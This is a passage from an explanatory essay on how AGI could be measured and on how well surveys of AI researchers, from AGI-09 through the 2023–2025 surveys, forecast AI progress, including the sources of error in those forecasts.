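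These problems weaken the case for using CHC theory to decide how much each ability should count more than the case for using it as a list of what to test. The goal is to match people, so a list of human abilities is relevant even if machines organise theirs differently. Hendrycks and colleagues also added things that ordinary intelligence tests mostly leave out, such as common sense and the tendency to invent facts. Burnell and colleagues draw on experiments and studies of patients as well as test scores. Such studies can reveal abilities that healthy people share, as Molaison's case did for memory.

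Even a high score in every domain would not show that a system is general. Aguilera Briones points out that breadth in the 2025 definition means covering many domains, not coping with new conditions. Fixing the ten domains in advance prevents a developer from counting only the ones its system is good at, but the developer could still train the system for each domain separately. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or testing on similar ones, which would catch memorised answers but wouldn't show how quickly the system could learn something unlike the test material.

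The definition also leaves unclear whether a system must act without being asked. A system might answer every question correctly but never identify a task that needs doing.

Real jobs also require a system to use many abilities together for a long time. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to show how performance on each faculty relates to real-world performance, and they recommend testing a system on its actual job before deploying it. Researchers could check a cognitive profile by using it to predict which month-long projects a system will finish. If two systems had the same profile but only one could finish the projects, the profile would be missing something important.

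## What researchers answered when asked about methods and progress

A cognitive profile shows where a system is weak today, but not which method will fix the weakness or how long that will take. To find out, people have mostly asked researchers, and many of their answers are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### The AGI-09 survey

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on AGI in Washington in March 2009. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and all but four of the 21 were doing AI research. The survey offered seven technical approaches:

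- neural networks;
- probability theory;
- uncertain logic, the family that includes Goertzel's own Probabilistic Logic Networks;
- evolutionary learning, which makes random changes to programs and keeps the ones that work best;
- a large hand-coded knowledge base, as in Cyc;
- mathematical theory;
- nonlinear dynamical systems, which model a mind as quantities that keep changing and affecting each other.

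Participants could also choose an "integrative design" that combined several of these, and a strong majority preferred that. None of the seven got strong support from more than a few people, though probability theory got the most.

This answer has held up fairly poorly. Most of the progress since 2009 has come from neural networks, and uncertain logic fell out of favor within a few years. Today's agents do combine a network with notes, search tools and proof checkers, as supporters of integration can point out, but engineers added these to a network that could already do most of what the agents do. Anyone who had divided their effort evenly among the seven approaches in 2009 would have put most of it into approaches other than neural networks.

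The participants also doubted that an extra $100 billion a year would speed up progress much. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, and several expected so much money to slow research down. This judgment now looks mistaken, because although ideas such as the transformer mattered, turning them into LLMs took enormous spending on computing.

The survey asked when AI would reach four milestones: matching a third-grader, passing the Turing test, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond the human level. Participants agreed only that going beyond the human level would not come before the others. One argued that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that passes as a person has to hide its superior abilities. Another thought that better language processing might let a machine pass a third-grade exam without being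 as intelligent as a third-grader. Both comments look perceptive now, since GPT-4.5 passed for human after researchers told it to adopt a humanlike persona, and LLMs passed school reading tests long before they could learn continuously as a child does.

The median participant gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040, according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research project that collects AI forecasts. When participants asked, the surveyors encouraged them to think of a one-hour test, so GPT-4.5's five-minute conversations don't show whether the forecast was right.

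### How far has your subfield come?

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, asked researchers about their field's past because they know more about it than about the future. He went back to a conference on probability in AI in 2012, and in *AI Progress Estimate* he guessed that probability-related areas had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability in 20 years. Over the next five years he asked other experienced researchers the same question. He had them judge each subfield as it was defined 20 years earlier, so that they couldn't pick topics that had since gone well.

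AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) collects the answers, which include these:

| Subfield | Who answered | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | – |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster |
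| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | – |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slower |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | – |

A subfield that covers 10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years would need another 180 years at the same pace, and one that covers 5% would need another 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries.

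"Fraction of the distance" has no agreed unit, so the same progress can produce very different estimates. Suppose people get 4% of words wrong, and 20 years of work has cut a speech recogniser's error rate from 64% to 32%. The program has removed 32 of the 60 percentage points that separated it from people, which is 53% of the distance. At the same number of points per year, it needs about 18 more years. Measured in halvings of the error rate, it has completed one of the four it needs, which is 25% of the distance. At one halving every 20 years, it needs another 60 years.

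The answers also disagree in ways that suggest respondents used different scales. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable. Faltings and Kautz said machines had reached human level at constraint satisfaction 20 years earlier, while Rossi, an expert in nearly the same subject, said 10%. Faltings and Kautz may have been thinking of solving a well-defined problem, and Rossi of everything a person does before the problem is well defined.

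It is strange to assume a constant rate of progress, because the resources behind that progress were not constant. If the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold in the 20 years before Hanson asked, then centuries of progress at the same rate would come with centuries of similar growth. AI Impacts later calculated a median wait of 372 years from the answers Hanson collected. Over that time, computing power would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>56</sup>, and it is hard to believe that AGI needs that much.

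The extrapolation failed most clearly for language. Cardie's 20% implied another 80 years, or until about 2093, and Kautz's 10% implied another 180. LLMs reached human level on most written language tasks within about a decade of both answers. Cardie's and Kautz's estimates of past progress could still be right, because a straight line ignores acceleration, and Kautz had noticed progress speeding up in the previous five years.

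A survey of machine-learning researchers in 2016 included a similar question, but asked how far the subfield had come since the respondent joined it. The answers implied a median wait of only 36 years from 2020. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* breaks them down by experience:

| Time in the subfield | Respondents | Median implied wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
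| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 years |

Newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen, or most of the progress may have been recent and veterans were averaging it with many slow years. Later events favour the second explanation. However, the answers were not very consistent, because people who named machine learning as a whole implied a shorter wait (32 years) than people who named a narrower area such as robotics (44 years), although the whole should take at least as long as its parts.

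### What machine-learning authors predicted

That question came from a survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey was sent to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people replied. Besides AGI, it covered 32 narrower milestones. For each one, respondents gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

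Seven of the milestones can be compared with events:

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players on new levels of *Angry Birds* | 2019 | Missed: programs were still well below people in 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Missed: robots fold clothes, but nobody has clearly shown one that matches the employee |
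| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 beat a human benchmark on 57 games in 2020 |
| Write a history essay that earns a high grade at school | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top mark in an advanced US history exam in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper in 2025, when the best human score had been 90 |
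| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | Largely met in 2026, except that people still choose most of the problems |

Both of the milestones that came late were among those respondents expected first, and the two mathematical milestones came decades early. Respondents may have judged difficulty partly by how hard a task is for people. Few people can do well in the Putnam contest and almost anyone can fold a shirt, but a computer can process and check the symbols in a proof, while a shirt changes shape whenever a robot touches it. Roboticists had known since the 1980s that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, but the forecasts barely reflected this.

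An event should happen before its 50% date about half the time. The two mathematical milestones are also closely related, so the errors in forecasting them count as one large error rather than two independent ones.

In 2023, when they had already seen GPT-4, researchers still made the same error of expecting AI to wire a house before it solved the hardest problems in mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 authors from six publication venues. The forecasts put the wiring of a new house 17 years away, publishable theorems 22 years away, and a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, 27 years away, around 2050. Robots still don't wire houses, but in September 2026, less than three years after the survey, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the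 Navier–Stokes problem. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours.

Forecasts for AGI itself changed little between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", the surveys' version of AGI, by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, so respondents were probably reacting to it.

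In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues again surveyed people who had answered a 2016 survey (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). The 49 whose answers they could match moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076, though in so small a group this could be chance. Yet respondents in 2019 were more optimistic about some individual tasks. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel in 2034, 25 years earlier than the 2016 forecast.

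Comparing one survey with the next can also mislead. The 2025 version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the predicted dates for 15 of 18 milestones had moved later since 2016. But the surveys kept every old milestone, even those machines had already reached, and the curve fitted to each answer allows only future dates. The predicted date for poker therefore moves later with each survey, although Pluribus beat professional players in 2019.

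### Scaling and symbolic methods

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked more directly about methods. AAAI (2025) combined chapters by a panel of 24 researchers with a survey of 475 people, two-thirds of them academics. Rossi, who had answered Hanson's question ten years earlier, led the project.

Seventy-six percent of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that most of the field, or at least of its academic part, did not share the leading companies' optimism. The prediction is hard to test because "current approaches" is not clearly defined. Since the survey, developers have given LLMs more training, more time to reason and places to keep notes. If AGI arrives this way, one side could call all of this scaling and the other could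 call the reasoning and notes new methods, so both could say they were right.

The survey also asked what minimum share of symbolic techniques a system would need for human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half, including 24.8% who said three-quarters or more. The other 38.2% said a quarter or less. A "share" is as hard to define here as it was in Hanson's question. For example, when an LLM writes a long proof and a small symbolic program checks it, the program might do only 1% of the computation but provide the whole guarantee that the proof is correct.

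Results in mathematics give some evidence against the majority view. A few months after the AAAI report appeared, LLMs reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a symbolic prover. They reasoned well above the level of most people, though only in one subject. Another answer in the survey has held up better. Combining learning with reasoning was rated very important by 76.9%, and the Lean projects of 2026 combined the two.

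### Forecasts from 2025

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same experts repeatedly, so its organisers can check earlier answers. In one round, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on a programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts had clearly expected slower progress, although later scores could be lower because the benchmark's problems change over time.

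A group that follows AI more closely did better over a shorter period. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a survey in which people predicted developments during 2025. Their median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Most of these forecasters expected human-level AI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* connects the survey with the view that automated AI research will cause a surge in capabilities. Such a group would have forecast poorly in a slow year, so one good year can't show whether its members have better judgment or just happened to expect fast progress in a year that had it.

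### Who answers, and how the question is put

Small changes of wording can move these forecasts by decades. Half the respondents in the 2023 survey gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of several fixed years. Both formats describe the same belief, but the first group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second group within 34 years. The surveyors don't know which wording is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The gap of about 70 years between automating all tasks and automating all jobs also appeared in the earlier surveys. One possible reason is that respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, before answering the question about all jobs.

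Forecast dates also depend on how the answers are averaged. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both require judgment. The 2016 forecast of when AI could write a bestselling novel may be an example. Grace and colleagues put the date at 2049, while Zhang and colleagues, who preferred a different way of combining answers, put it at 2059.

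The options in a survey can also influence the answers. LEAP asked experts to compare slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, and *Introducing LEAP* reports an average of 28% for slow and 23% for rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that even the slow scenario includes household robots that other forecasters did not expect until about 2032. Experts who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes had no option that matched their view.

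AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) notes that people who attend AGI conferences are likely to be optimists, since pessimists rarely choose to work on AGI, but that they probably also have the most relevant expertise. At AI@50 in 2006, where few participants worked on AGI, 41% of those polled said computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Bias doesn't necessarily make a group's forecasts less accurate. If AGI arrives in the next few years, the enthusiasts' forecasts from 2009 will have been closer than the machine-learning authors' forecasts from 2016.

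Surveying a whole profession reduces this problem only if enough people reply, and in 2023 about 15% of those invited did. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that the surveyors looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were 16% less likely than average to respond, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years sooner than other respondents. The published dates may therefore be slightly later than the whole profession would have given.

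Even a perfectly representative survey would ask researchers for long-range forecasts, which they rarely get to practise. Someone who predicts AGI in 40 years may never learn whether they were right, while a weather forecaster finds out the next day. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found that experts' dates for AGI were not converging and looked no different from those of non-experts. Armstrong and colleagues thought the Dartmouth group's credentials should have made it far more reliable than the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who attacked the field's early optimism, but Dreyfus turned out to be nearer the truth.

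Specialists also know the difficulties of their own work better than those of other people's work. The 2023 survey asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The largest group of answers, 91, fell under computing and mathematics, the subjects these respondents knew best, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Some respondents may have reasoned that people will be needed to build AI until it has taken over everything else. But AI has since advanced fastest in computing and mathematics.
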